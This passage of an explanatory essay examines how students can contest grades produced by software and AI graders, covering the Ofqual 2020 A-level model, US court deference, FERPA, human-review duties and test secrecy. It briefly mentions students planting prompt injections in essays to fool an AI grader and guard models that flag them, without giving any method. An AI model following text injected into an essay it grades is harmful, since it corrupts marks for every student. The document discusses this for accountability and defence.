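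Universities can fairly reply that an academic may have written the rubric, tested the grader on past essays and decided that its marks were good enough to use, all of which takes expertise. Academics also exercise judgement when they write the answer key for a multiple-choice test, and nobody expects an expert to mark each pupil's answers. But the key settles every possible answer in advance, while an essay rubric leaves much of the judgement until someone reads the essay. Dickinson's argument is therefore strongest for long, open-ended work.

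Dickinson describes no OIA decision on a mark that a university admitted AI had produced, so the argument seems untested. Even if it succeeded, the OIA couldn't decide that an essay deserved 68. It would more likely recommend that an academic mark the essay properly, and the new mark could be the same.

### The A-level algorithm of 2020

England has already had one national dispute over grades calculated by software. In 2020, the pandemic forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. It worried that the estimates would be too generous, so it designed a statistical model to adjust them.

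For most classes, the model used the ranking but not the teachers' estimated grades. In outline, it calculated the share of pupils at a school who should get grade $k$ as

$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, $q_k$ is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, and $p_k$ is the share predicted in the same way for the previous pupils. The share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available is $r$. Suppose 10 percent of a school's pupils had got the top grade in recent years, the predictions were 14 percent for this year's pupils and 12 percent for the previous ones, and $r$ was 0.9. The school would then get top grades for 11.8 percent of its pupils, starting from the top of the ranking.

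An outstanding pupil could not get the top grade if nobody at the school had recently earned it and this year's group looked similar on paper. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools because more of their classes were that small.

On August 13, 2020, pupils learned that the model had lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' grades. Many protested, and some prepared to sue. Four days later the government abandoned the model and gave pupils their teachers' grades, or the model's grade if that was higher.

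Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, so its procedure was unusually open. This helped critics find faults in the model but gave individual pupils very little to use in an appeal. There was no exam script to compare with a standard, and pupils could not appeal against their teachers' rankings on academic grounds. Schools could appeal if, for example, the exam board had used the wrong data. But a pupil whose data were correct could still have an undeserved grade even though everyone had followed the procedure.

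Ofqual also argued that the grades were not automated decisions under data protection law, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. But for a typical class, no person decided whether a particular pupil deserved an A or a B. Because the government backed down, no court ruled on whether ranking the pupils counted as enough human involvement.

### Why American courts rarely change grades

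American courts generally defer to schools on grades unless nonacademic factors affected the grade, as Walsh reports in *What Happens When Parents Take Schools to Court Over Their Kids' Grades* (2026). In 1993, a federal court in Indiana struck down a school rule that cut a pupil's grades by 4 percent for each day of suspension, because the penalty had nothing to do with what the pupil had learned.

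Two Supreme Court cases explain much of the deference. In 1978 the Court decided that a public university could dismiss a medical student for poor academic work without a formal hearing, since courts are badly placed to evaluate academic performance. In 1985 it upheld the University of Michigan's decision to drop Scott Ewing without letting him retake an important medical exam he had failed. A court could intervene only if the decision departed so far from academic norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

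That wording allows an argument much like Dickinson's. If nobody at a public university read an essay, a student could say that nobody exercised professional judgment on it. But both cases concerned dismissals, and the Court only assumed that Ewing had a constitutional right at stake. Courts have usually found no such right in a single grade. Private universities aren't bound by these constitutional rules, so their students mostly have to show that the university broke its own published promises.

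Students accused of trying to fool a grader may have more protection than students who think their mark is too low. The 1978 decision distinguished academic judgments from discipline. Public schools must normally tell students what they are accused of and hear their side before suspending them. If a guard model wrongly flags an essay for prompt injection and the school suspends the student, the student could demand a hearing. If the school only gives the essay a zero, the student's right to a hearing is less certain.

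The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents and adult students inspect education records within 45 days of a request. An AI grader's stored comments would probably count if the school keeps them with the student's name, whereas a teacher's unrecorded impression leaves nothing to inspect. Students can also ask the school to correct a grade it recorded wrongly, but not one they think was undeserved. The Court of Justice set a similar limit in *Nowak*.

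Most disputes therefore depend on the institution's own rules, which can be restrictive. At the University of Wisconsin, the Law School Student Handbook's *Grading Grievances* (2025) lets students challenge the fairness of an exam but not a particular grade. They can't appeal on the ground that the grading criteria were bad or misapplied. Once an instructor has submitted a grade, only an error in computation or transcription can justify changing it.

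Such a rule fits some software errors badly. A program that adds up the marks incorrectly has clearly made a computation error. If it drops the last page of an essay because the text is too long, a student could call that a transcription error, though the school might disagree. If an LLM overlooks the evidence a student cited, as in Liam Roselle's case, it has misapplied the criteria, and the rule allows no appeal even if the mistake is obvious. Students could still challenge the use of an unreliable grader as unfair to the whole class.

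### What a human reviewer has to do

Legal protections in Europe and Britain depend heavily on whether a person really reviewed the mark. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For a grade, that means at least the student's answer, the rubric and, on appeal, the student's objection.

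The software's mark can too easily influence even a competent reviewer. In a January 2026 working paper quoted by Wonkhe, Ofqual warned about this "anchoring effect" and noted that people may be worse at checking a mark than at marking from scratch. The experiment with Greek teachers supports the concern. Ofqual says people can avoid the problem by marking in parallel, without seeing the software's mark. It also acknowledges that properly reviewing every answer eliminates any gain in efficiency.

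A student thanked an engineering teacher for an encouraging comment that the teacher had never seen. The teacher's grading tool had been returning AI-written marks and comments automatically. In response, the teacher wrote in EdSurge, they removed that feature in April 2026 and now check each draft before a student sees it. If a student contests a mark, the teacher regrades the work by hand. This arrangement is sensible, although the teacher still sees the software's suggestion during the first check.

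An institution can test whether its reviewers assess essays themselves or just approve the software's marks. In the Texas random check, people who could not see the engine's score for ideas gave the same score as the engine on only 54 percent of essays. If reviewers who could see such scores left 99 percent of them unchanged, they would almost certainly be relying on the software. The institution can also check how long reviews take, since someone who approves 300 essays in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each. It could also insert some deliberately wrong marks and count how many the reviewers correct.

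Reviewing only contested marks takes much less work than reviewing them all, and the GDPR allows it when an exception to Article 22 applies and the safeguards are in place. But most students with good grounds may never appeal, as happened at Bar-Ilan, so a university that relies on appeals should also have people mark a random sample of uncontested work.

### Confidential tests and secret methods

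Testing agencies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Good questions are expensive to write and try out, and agencies reuse some of them to compare one year's students with another's, which doesn't work if the later students have memorized the answers. Publishing the exact grading prompt could also help someone write a more convincing injection. The companies that build graders also want to keep information from their competitors.

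But students can't point out an error in something they aren't allowed to see. In 1979 New York passed a law that required companies to release the questions and answers of college admissions tests after use. Disclosure soon led to a correction on a related test, the PSAT. One question asked how many faces would remain visible if someone glued a triangular pyramid to a matching face of a square pyramid, with all edges the same length. The official answer was seven, because the shapes have nine faces between them and the glue hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, had answered five. In two places, a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as the neighboring face of the other, so each pair becomes a single face. ETS agreed in 1981 and raised about 240,000 scores.

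Even a grader who applied the answer key perfectly would have missed that mistake, because the key was wrong. An LLM would miss such a mistake too if it relied on the official answer as heavily as the models in Lin's experiment did.

Agencies could release most of what students need without exposing a whole bank of questions. They could publish questions they don't plan to reuse, and let students read the others under supervision, along with their answers and the reasons for their marks. Seeing the essays alone isn't enough, as Texas districts found when they could read zero-scored essays but not discuss the scoring. An independent expert who sees the confidential rubric could decide disputes about questions still in use.

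Commercial secrecy is harder to justify when a public body uses the software for serious decisions. Houston teachers sued their school district because it could dismiss them for low performance scores that they could not check. A private company calculated the scores with secret software. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' constitutional claim to go to trial, and the district later settled. The judge did not think the company had to reveal its trade secrets. If a public agency can't give people a fair way to challenge a secret score, the remedy is to stop basing such decisions on it. The teachers could make this claim because the Constitution protected their jobs, a protection that courts have rarely extended to a student's grade.
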